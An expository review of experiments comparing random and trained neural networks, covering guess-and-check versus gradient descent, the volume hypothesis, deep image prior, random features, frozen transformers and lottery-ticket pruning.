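Gradient descent may mostly find the same kind of network that random search would, only faster. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples and recorded how often each set of test labels occurred. They then estimated how often random networks that fit the training examples would produce the same test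 labels. The two probabilities correlated closely for images, film reviews and radar data, and they concluded that the architecture is the main source of generalization.

The experiments used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks, rather than drawing random networks until some fitted the data, and the networks were chosen to be fairly wide to match it. In theory, training changes the features least in very wide networks, so the close agreement may not carry over to narrower ones.

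Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew networks at random using a guess-and-check procedure. It sets every weight to a random number between −1 and 1, tests whether the network labels all training images correctly, and starts over if it doesn't. The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image), with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to tell apart two classes of images, given between 2 and 32 training examples. The training sets were small because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Coin flips would label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion.

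Guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Fitting the training set didn't guarantee this accuracy, since a network of this size can fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. The proposed explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't.

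In slides for a talk about the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with a similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without this restriction, SGD would have done much better, because most of the guessed networks had a higher loss. Reaching a low loss is part of what gradient descent does, so matching the networks on loss removes some of the effect under study.

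*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared SGD with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, and found that SGD's advantage depended on the initialization. Each method produced 2,000 LeNets that correctly labeled the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

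The weight scale affects SGD but not guess-and-check, because scaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change which class it chooses. With SGD, large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls while some images are still close to the boundary. The random networks had therefore tied with networks that SGD had trained badly.

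Peleg and Hein also used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, which improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. The best solutions must therefore be rare among those that fit the training data. Still, the guessed networks' accuracy of 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from guessing labels, and the architecture seems to be responsible. When Teney and colleagues repeated guess-and-check with their sine-wave architecture, the networks no longer generalized well.

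Wider networks did better with SGD, but guess-and-check gained almost nothing from width, so Peleg and Hein credit the improvement to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and usually didn't help SGD. Random deep networks also fit the training images less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. But they may instead compute simpler ones, because deep random ReLU networks make all inputs look alike, and a network that puts every image in the same class can't fit a training set with two classes.

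### Larger training sets

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reply that these experiments used too few images to settle the matter. They studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, trained on up to 600 images from ten classes. Guess-and-check would be hopeless at this size, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many weight settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

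The table gives results for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing instead of digits.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
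| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes the main factor as data accumulate. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, and the ratio of errors shows a less consistent trend. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that gradient descent's advantage fades is therefore weaker than the shrinking gap suggests.

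Theory supports part of the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the training data. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data, the large one generalizes once the number of examples is well above w·d·W·D, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, this product is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The large network generalizes because it can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways. Only the connections that feed the small network's few units have to be right, and the rest can take almost any value.

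The required number of examples still grows with W, so the theorem doesn't explain why wider networks often do better. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simpler model, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. The width result fits Peleg and Hein's view that SGD is what makes width useful, but the depth result is the opposite of what they saw in image classifiers.

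These experiments don't show that random search could replace training in large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 50 best versions, combined their answers by vote, and mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training. The same search fails around the random starting weights of an untrained network because good solutions are too rare there. In a small test model that predicts curves, 1,000 random changes to untrained weights barely changed the shape of its predictions. Large models therefore still need gradient descent to reach a region where random search works.

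### Fitting a random network to one image

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, kept gradient descent and removed the training set. Image restoration networks usually learn from many pairs of damaged and clean pictures. Ulyanov and colleagues used only the damaged picture and a convolutional network with random weights. To remove noise from a picture x₀, the method works as follows:

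1. Fill an array z with random numbers and keep it fixed.
2. Feed z into the network, which outputs a picture f_θ(z), where θ stands for the weights.
3. Adjust θ by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between f_θ(z) and x₀.
4. Stop before the output matches x₀ exactly, and use the output as the restored picture.

To fill in missing parts of a picture, the researcher compares the network's output with only the intact pixels. To enlarge a picture, the researcher shrinks the output before comparing it with the small original. In both tasks many different outputs fit the data equally well, in the same way that many networks fit 16 digits, so the result depends on which output the fitted network produces.

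Noise removal requires stopping early because the target in step 3 is the noisy picture, which a large network can eventually reproduce, noise included. The method works because the network reproduces edges, smooth areas and repeated textures well before the noise. The tangent kernel may explain this order. If ordinary image content lies mostly along the kernel's large components, which the network learns fastest, and noise is spread over all of them, the picture will be nearly complete while most of the noise is still missing. *Priors in Deep Image Restoration and Enhancement* (2022), a survey, lists preventing this overfitting as one of the two main directions of later work on the method.

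The network's weights are random only at the start, when its output bears no relation to the picture. Gradient descent then fits them to that one picture, so calling the resulting network "untrained" is not strictly accurate. It has still learned nothing from any other image, so comparing it with a conventional restoration network measures the value of a training set. The comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of gradient descent and the stopping time, because all three shape the result. To isolate the architecture's effect, a researcher would have to fit several architectures to the same picture in the same way.

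*DeepRED* (2019) summarizes the original results. In noise removal, the deep image prior did slightly worse than CBM3D, a strong hand-designed method that also needs no training. In enlarging pictures, it did clearly better than simple interpolation but worse than networks trained on many images. *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) puts it about 1 decibel above interpolation and about 2 decibels below trained networks. This means that interpolation's squared error is about 26% higher than the deep image prior's, which is about 58% higher than a trained network's.

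## Experiments that train only a few parameters of a random network

Researchers can freeze most of a random network and train a small part of it on an ordinary dataset. The smallest such part is a linear readout on the last layer, which leaves the representation untrained. Other experiments also train scaling factors inside the network, the vectors that represent input words, or small corrections to every weight matrix. Training more parameters generally raises accuracy but makes it harder to tell how much the random weights contributed.

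### Random filters for images

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, tested convolutional networks with random filters. Fixed steps after the filters dropped the sign of each response (rectification), evened out local contrast (normalization) and merged neighboring responses (pooling). A network with one layer of random filters and a linear readout recognized 53% of the objects in Caltech-101, a small collection of photographs in 101 categories. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%.

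Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, looked for the reason. They analyzed a unit that applies one filter at every position in an image patch, squares the responses and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, the unit's activation is, up to a constant,

p(x) = Σ_ν |F(ν)|² |X(ν)|²

Each frequency ν is a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction, and F(ν) and X(ν) measure how strongly the filter and the patch contain it. For a patch of fixed overall strength, the sum is largest if the patch contains only the stripes that are strongest in the filter. A random filter contains many frequencies, but squaring exaggerates the differences in their strengths. If its two strongest frequencies have strengths 3 and 2, the unit responds 2.25 times as much to the first. Shifting the stripes within the patch doesn't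 change the sum. A random filter followed by pooling therefore detects stripes of a particular width and direction anywhere in its patch, which is useful for recognizing objects. Without the wrap-around, stripes are still close to the best input.

To test this explanation, Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at each position, so the units were no longer convolutional. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, both in grayscale. These networks still did significantly better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, so random nonlinear features help a linear readout even without convolution, and frequency selectivity is only part of the explanation.

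Saxe and colleagues also compared 11 architectures with different filter sizes, pooling sizes and spacings. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better architecture. Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training, so their random-weight accuracy could be used to rank them. On both datasets, the architecture that did best after training was among the top three with random weights. For CIFAR-10, evaluating a typical architecture took one hour with random weights and 28 hours with training. They recommend averaging over several seeds.

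### Larger image datasets

On CIFAR-10, the best random network of Saxe and colleagues reached 53.2% accuracy and the best trained one reached 59.5%. The gap is small partly because training methods were weak in 2011. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports 93.3% on the color version of CIFAR-10 for a fully trained ResNet-110, a convolutional network with 110 layers and residual connections. A small gain over an untrained baseline can therefore mean that the network was poorly trained.

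Random features did much worse on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. When Frankle and colleagues trained only the output layer of a random 200-layer ResNet, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 2.7% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The network's depth may partly explain the low accuracy, since random layers tend to make different inputs look alike. A shallow network designed for random filters might have done better, so the result doesn't show the best accuracy random features can reach on ImageNet.

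### Random sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a list of word vectors into one vector for the whole sentence. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with three random ones:

- A random projection multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and then pools the results. It ignores word order.
- A random LSTM is an untrained recurrent network, which reads the words one at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next.
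- An echo state network is a simpler random recurrent network, scaled so that the influence of earlier words gradually fades.

They trained only a linear classifier on the sentence vectors. The table gives accuracy on four of their ten tasks. "Best random" is the highest accuracy among the three random encoders on each task.

| Task | Pooled word vectors | Best random | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
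| Favorable or unfavorable film review | 77.3% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Favorable or unfavorable product review | 78.6% | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Type of question | 81.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Averaged over all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points above the best random encoder, while SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below it. SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. The comparison also slightly favors the random encoders because it uses the best of three for each task.

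The random encoders did well partly because their vectors were larger. The pooled word vectors have 300 dimensions, while the random encoders in the table have 4,096. On question types, a random projection to 4,096 dimensions alone raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. A researcher who compares a large trained encoder with small pooled vectors will therefore attribute to training a gain that comes from the extra dimensions.

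The encoder is untrained, but it uses word vectors that were trained earlier on large amounts of text. Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of such systems comes from the word vectors. Their comparison directly supports a narrower claim, that training the encoder adds little on these tasks once good word vectors are available. Measuring the vectors' contribution would require testing random vectors as well.

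Wieting and Kiela also quote Rahimi and Recht, who sometimes react to a success of random features by thinking "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." The remark is about the difficulty of the problem and doesn't imply that the trained network learned nothing. SkipThought did no better than the random encoders on average, but it beat them on tests that depend on word order, so it had learned something that the ten benchmarks hardly measure.

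### Scaling and shifting random features

Batch normalization is a standard component of image networks. It rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images, then multiplies it by a number γ and adds a number β. Frankle and colleagues trained only γ and β and froze all other parameters, including those of the output layer, at their random starting values.

ResNet-110 has 1.7 million parameters, of which 8,300 (0.48%) are the scales and shifts in its batch normalization layers. Training only these gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Deeper networks, which have more random features, did better. Accuracy rose from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 32% of images. Training the output layer too raised the best top-five accuracy to 57%.

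The normalization parameters γ and β matter because of their position in the network. As a control, Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights per feature. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and top-five accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. Matching the accuracy from training γ and β required training between 8 and 16 weights per feature.

Training pushed γ very close to zero for between a quarter and a third of the features. Setting these values to exactly zero didn't reduce accuracy, so training had in effect disabled those features. The network solved the task partly by selecting among its random features, which is similar to pruning.

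The features in these networks depend on the training data even though the filters are random, so the result isn't evidence about untrained representations. A unit in the second layer has frozen weights, but its inputs have passed through the trained γ and β of the first layer. Changing these parameters changes which images activate the unit, and the effect compounds over a hundred layers. The theoretical limits on random features with a trained readout therefore don't apply. In the 200-layer network, training only the output layer gave 2.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while also training γ and β gave 57%.

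### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the internal layers of a random transformer. They trained the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each input token and its position, and the readout that turns the last layer's activations into a prediction. Their four main tasks were:

- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199;
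- finding the value paired with a given marker earlier in a sequence;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

A two-layer random transformer with 1,024 units per layer solved all four tasks perfectly. A fully trained LSTM of the same width got 53% on ten-digit addition. The next table shows test accuracy when the researchers trained only some of these parameters.

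| Task | Readout only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Finding a paired value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

With only a readout, the network did no better than guessing at addition with remainder, where chance is 0.5%. The solution that training found for this task helps explain why. The trained embeddings arranged the numbers around a circle, so that each number corresponded to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The cosine of a sum of angles is

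cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The embeddings can supply the sines and cosines, but the frozen layers have to multiply them. Random nonlinear units can approximate these products well enough for a readout to use. On this account, the random layers provide a general ability to combine inputs, and training arranges the numbers on a circle.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training. This is true in the sense that the frozen layers can carry out the computation given the right encoding. But they found that encoding by gradient descent on the task. The transformer can't add when initialized, and for modular addition, learning the encoding contributed more to the solution than the frozen layers did.

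Training only the embeddings failed when the task required the layers to store a lot of information. In one experiment, the network had to memorize a randomly chosen number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained transformer memorized 80.5% of these associations, and one with frozen layers memorized 4.5%. The frozen transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less information per trainable parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

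Language was also difficult. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 units per layer and about 10 million trained parameters had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 when fully trained. These losses are equivalent to choosing the next token from about 14 and 4 equally likely options, respectively. A fully trained network with 32 units per layer and 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random transformer. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense, and adding frozen layers didn't help.

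Zhong and Andreas attribute both the successes and the failures to what they call subspace selection: the trained embeddings confine activations to a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute something useful. To test this, they had a 512-unit random transformer imitate smaller random transformers. Its error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32 units.

In principle, a random network can be adapted to a task through its input alone, without changing any weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel method that averages known answers, weighted by similarity. The prompt has to supply the information about the task.

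### Frozen language models on other kinds of data

A frozen random transformer can also be the baseline for a frozen trained one. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and applied it to images, proteins and strings of bits. They froze its attention and feedforward layers and trained the input layer, the output layer, the position embeddings and the scale and shift parameters of layer normalization. On CIFAR-10, the parameters they trained made up about 0.086% of the total. They did the same with a randomly initialized GPT-2.

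The pretrained version was better on six of the seven tasks, and both versions solved the seventh perfectly. On a memory task, the model saw five long strings of bits and then had to restore one of them with half its bits hidden. The pretrained model got 100% of the bits right and the random one got 75.8%. Copying the visible bits and guessing the rest would give 75%, so the random model had learned almost nothing about the task.

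Lu and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 with random weights whose scale matched that of the pretrained weights in each layer. It scored 100% on the memory task and 97.2% on handwritten digits, where the pretrained model scored 98.0% and the ordinary random one 91.7%. On these tasks, most of the apparent benefit of learning from text came from the scale of the weights. But on CIFAR-10, the rescaled random network scored 56.5%, below both the ordinary random network (61.7%) and the pretrained one (68.2%).

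Lu and colleagues' most striking claim was that the frozen pretrained model matched transformers trained in full. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) attributed this result to the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate for almost all tasks, just below the point where full training breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks, trying a wide range of learning rates for every type of network. ListOps consists of nested operations on lists of digits. In the last row of the table, the network receives the image one pixel at a time.

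| Task | Random, fixed rate | Pretrained, fixed rate | Random, tuned | Pretrained, tuned | Full training from scratch, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 34.3% | 38.4% | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% |
| MNIST | 91.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 68.2% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 36.1% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% |

Full training did best on every task, but the pretrained layers still beat the random ones. Their lead over the random layers shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST and grew from 2.5 to 10.5 on CIFAR-10 by pixel. The two setups also differed in other details, and Rothermel and colleagues had corrected an error in the ListOps data. Still, a researcher who tunes the learning rate for only the pretrained or only the random network, or for neither, can't trust the measured size of the lead.

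*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) repeated the comparison with six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google. On three bit-string tasks, the frozen pretrained layers got between 18% and 25% of bits wrong. Frozen random layers of the same width got 28% to 31% wrong at copying, 38% at addition, and 47% to 49% at a task in which each new bit depends on its neighbors, where guessing would get 50% wrong. In a simulated robot task with two cubes, a single pretrained layer succeeded in 60% of attempts on average and a random one in about 1%.

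These results point in the same direction as those from 2021, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the robot task, two of the three runs with the pretrained layer did very well and the third failed completely. The random Gemma layer also used the wrong scaling in its attention mechanism, so Bektursun added a random layer with the correct scaling. That layer failed too, but Bektursun ran it with only one seed. On the bit-string tasks, all the frozen networks used the same learning rate, so Rothermel and colleagues' objection applies again.

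### How the trained part changes the gap

The gap between frozen pretrained and frozen random networks also depends on which other parameters the researchers train. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer on ListOps, the 12-layer pretrained network got 33% and the random one 17%. Training the full set of small parameters narrowed the gap from 16 points to 4.

Training a few parameters can also widen the gap between pretrained and random networks. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models represent who did what to whom in a sentence. With trainable word embeddings, frozen pretrained layers beat frozen random layers by 12 to 19 points in the two larger model sizes. When all embeddings were frozen except that of one separator token, the lead was 3 to 4 points, which was still statistically significant. The larger gap reflected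 both what the pretrained layers already contained and how well new embeddings could adapt to them. The smaller gap could understate the pretrained layers' advantage, because training a single token may not be enough for the task.

Researchers who want to know what a frozen network already represents should therefore train only a readout. They can train more parameters to find out how useful the frozen weights are as a starting point, but the random network is then no longer strictly an untrained baseline.

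In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a random network and add a low-rank adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices, to its weight matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. On nine benchmarks, with models of up to 900 million parameters, this recovered 96% to 100% of the performance of full training while training between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters. Because the adapters can alter the computation throughout the network, the result is mainly evidence about how few trainable parameters learning needs, and provides little evidence about what the random weights could do alone.

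At the other extreme, researchers freeze only one component. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained language models in the style of Llama, Meta's family of open models, but froze the query and key weights at random values. These weights determine how much attention each token pays to the others. On a set of educational web pages, the loss was 3.16 with frozen weights and 3.05 with full training. On a retrieval task, the model with frozen weights scored 97% and the fully trained one scored 100%.

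Training could still change the attention patterns by changing the tokens' representations, because the attention between two tokens depends on these as well as on the query and key weights. Dong and colleagues prevented this in another model, which mixes tokens in fixed random proportions whatever the input. Its loss on the web pages rose to 4.08 and its retrieval accuracy fell to 11%. Yet it classified restaurant and business reviews as favorable or unfavorable with 92.6% accuracy, slightly better than the fully trained transformer's 90.6%. A test on the reviews alone would have suggested that learned attention was unnecessary.

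## Pruning experiments with lottery tickets and masked random networks

Training only the normalization parameters of a random network works partly by switching off some of its features. Pruning instead sets some individual weights to zero. A mask has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. Researchers can apply a mask to a network's random starting weights, then either train the remaining weights or test the network without training. If the masked network does well, they still have to find out how much of its performance is due to the weights and how much to the mask.

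### The lottery ticket procedure

Magnitude pruning removes the weights that are closest to zero after training. Researchers usually train the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy, and they can often remove more than 90% of the weights this way. The sparse network takes less compute to run, but researchers must train the full network first. Training only the sparse network would take less compute, but sparse networks that start from new random weights usually end up less accurate.

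In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) instead gave the sparse network the random weights it had before training. Their procedure is:

1. Draw random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

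About 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. The sparse network is a winning ticket if it matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that dense networks with random weights contain such tickets. A large network would then be easy to train because it contains so many subnetworks that some are likely to start with favorable weights. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains one of these, but did not test this.

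The simplest example in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" was a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits. A pruned subnetwork, or ticket, with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with as few as about 3.6% of the weights were at least as accurate as the full network.

### The same mask with new weights

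The mask comes from a trained network, so it alone could explain these results. To test the role of the initial weights, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask of each of five tickets and redrew the weights three times from the same distribution. The redrawn networks became less accurate than the full network once only 21.1% of the weights remained, while the tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, the tickets reached their lowest held-out loss 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn networks and were half a percentage point more accurate.

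The mask helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, redrawn networks with two or four convolutional layers at first kept or even improved their accuracy as the researchers pruned them, and fell behind only with heavier pruning.

Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the weights they had pruned, which counts against the idea that the ticket's weights started close to their trained values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that the signs of the initial weights matter most. When they redrew the weights but kept each one's original sign, the sparse networks trained much better than with random signs. When they gave all the kept weights in a layer the same size, with their original signs, the networks matched the original ticket. The useful part of the initialization in these small networks therefore amounts to one bit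 per weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has difficulty moving weights across zero.

### The dispute over learning rates

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) questioned whether a pruned network needs any of its old weights. They mostly studied structured pruning, which removes whole filters or layers and leaves a smaller ordinary network. Training these smaller networks from new random weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning the trained weights. For one pruned version of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, fine-tuning gave 72.6% accuracy, and training from scratch with about as much computation as the large network gave 73.0%. They concluded that the useful product of structured pruning is the architecture.

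When individual weights are pruned, fine-tuning the remaining trained weights sometimes gives higher accuracy than training the pruned network from scratch. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet with fine-tuning and 74.9% from scratch. But fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so this result doesn't show that the network's original random weights were better than other random weights.

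To test that, Liu and colleagues repeated the lottery ticket comparison on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. The table gives test accuracy after one round of pruning.

| Network and share pruned | Learning rate | Full network | Original initial weights | Redrawn weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
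| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate, which gave worse results overall. In both networks, redrawn weights at the higher rate beat the original weights at the lower rate.

Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find winning tickets in larger networks at a learning rate of 0.1. They succeeded with VGG-19 when they used warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate from zero at the start of training. These tickets matched the full network with up to 98.5% of the weights removed. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) puts the limit at 99%. Frankle and Carbin replied to Liu and colleagues that redrawn weights are good enough under moderate pruning, up to about 80% for VGG-19, and that the original weights matter beyond that.

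*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) argues that some tickets had won only because the full network was poorly trained. In one example, a ResNet-20 trained for 78 passes through CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.005 reached 88.0% accuracy, its ticket 87.1% and a redrawn network 80.3%. With 160 passes, the scores were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, which put the ticket clearly behind the full network. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

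Ma and colleagues therefore require a ticket to match the full network at its best learning rate, and to beat redrawn weights at any learning rate. They tested several networks on four image datasets and found no ticket that clearly met this standard, though two came close. Some tickets did meet the original, weaker standard on small datasets. Even in the example above, the ticket beat the redrawn network by 4.5 points after the longer training. So the initial weights can have a large effect under some training settings without giving the best sparse network, let alone one as good as a well-trained full network.

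### Rewinding to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the reason why larger networks had no winning tickets under standard training. They made two copies of a network and trained them on the same images in different random orders, with different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the two sets of trained weights W₁ and W₂,

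W(α) = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

and measured the error as α went from 0 to 1. If the error rose by less than two percentage points along the way, they called the network stable. The two copies had then ended up in the same low-error region, whatever the order of the images.

The small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. The larger networks became stable only after some training. When both copies started from the random initial weights, their mixtures did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore changed step 4 of the lottery ticket procedure to reset the remaining weights to their values after k steps of training, which is known as rewinding. When k was large enough, the sparse networks became stable too, and at about the same k they began to match the full network's accuracy.

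| Network and dataset | Sparse network becomes stable | Full network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5 passes through the data (5.5%) | 18 passes (20%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 6 passes (3.5%) | 28 passes (16%) |

The mask may explain the link between stability and accuracy, because it removes the weights that ended up small in one training run. If retraining leads to a different region, the network may need some of the weights the mask removed. The experiments show that stability and accuracy appear together, but they don't prove that one causes the other. Warmup and low learning rates, which had made winning tickets possible, also made the sparse networks stable from the start.

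Without rewinding, the pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network. The same mask with redrawn initial weights reached 73.4%, and a random mask reached 73.1%. Together, the original initial weights and the chosen mask improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

A rewound network no longer has random weights. By step 500, the ResNet-20 has processed 64,000 images, more than one pass through CIFAR-10. For larger networks under standard training, these results therefore support the weaker hypothesis that trainable sparse networks exist soon after training begins.

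### Shuffling the mask within each layer

Finding a ticket this way takes more computation than training the full network, since that training has to happen first. Several methods try to choose the mask before any training. SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and removes the weights whose products are closest to zero, since these should affect the loss least. GraSP tries to keep the weights that help error signals flow through the network. SynFlow uses no data and favors weights on strong paths from input to output. All three methods score each weight individually, and their designers usually attribute the methods' success to the choice of important connections.

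Methods that score weights to decide which to prune generally beat random pruning, but random pruning is a weak control. It removes about the same share of every layer, which can leave very few weights in small layers. In VGG-19, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million, so keeping 1.5% of each leaves only about 26 weights in the first. A scoring method could beat random pruning just by removing a smaller share of the weights in small layers.

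A better control shuffles the mask within each layer, so that each layer keeps the same number of weights but in random positions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, applied it to SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning of the initial weights. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four methods. Keeping the original mask but redrawing the initial weights didn't reduce accuracy either. The methods had found good values for how many weights to keep in each layer, but choosing specific weights within a layer gave no further benefit.

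In another test, the researchers reversed the scores, keeping the weights that each method rated least important. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning but not for GraSP, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind GraSP's scores. SynFlow sometimes did better after shuffling because its original masks remove entire units. In ResNet-18, the original mask removed 69% of units, and shuffling reduced this to 3.5%.

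Magnitude pruning of untrained weights removes a larger share of some layers than others without measuring how important the weights are. The initialization rule gives some layers smaller random weights, so a single cutoff for the whole network removes more of those layers. When the researchers gave every layer the same weight scale, this method became equivalent to random pruning.

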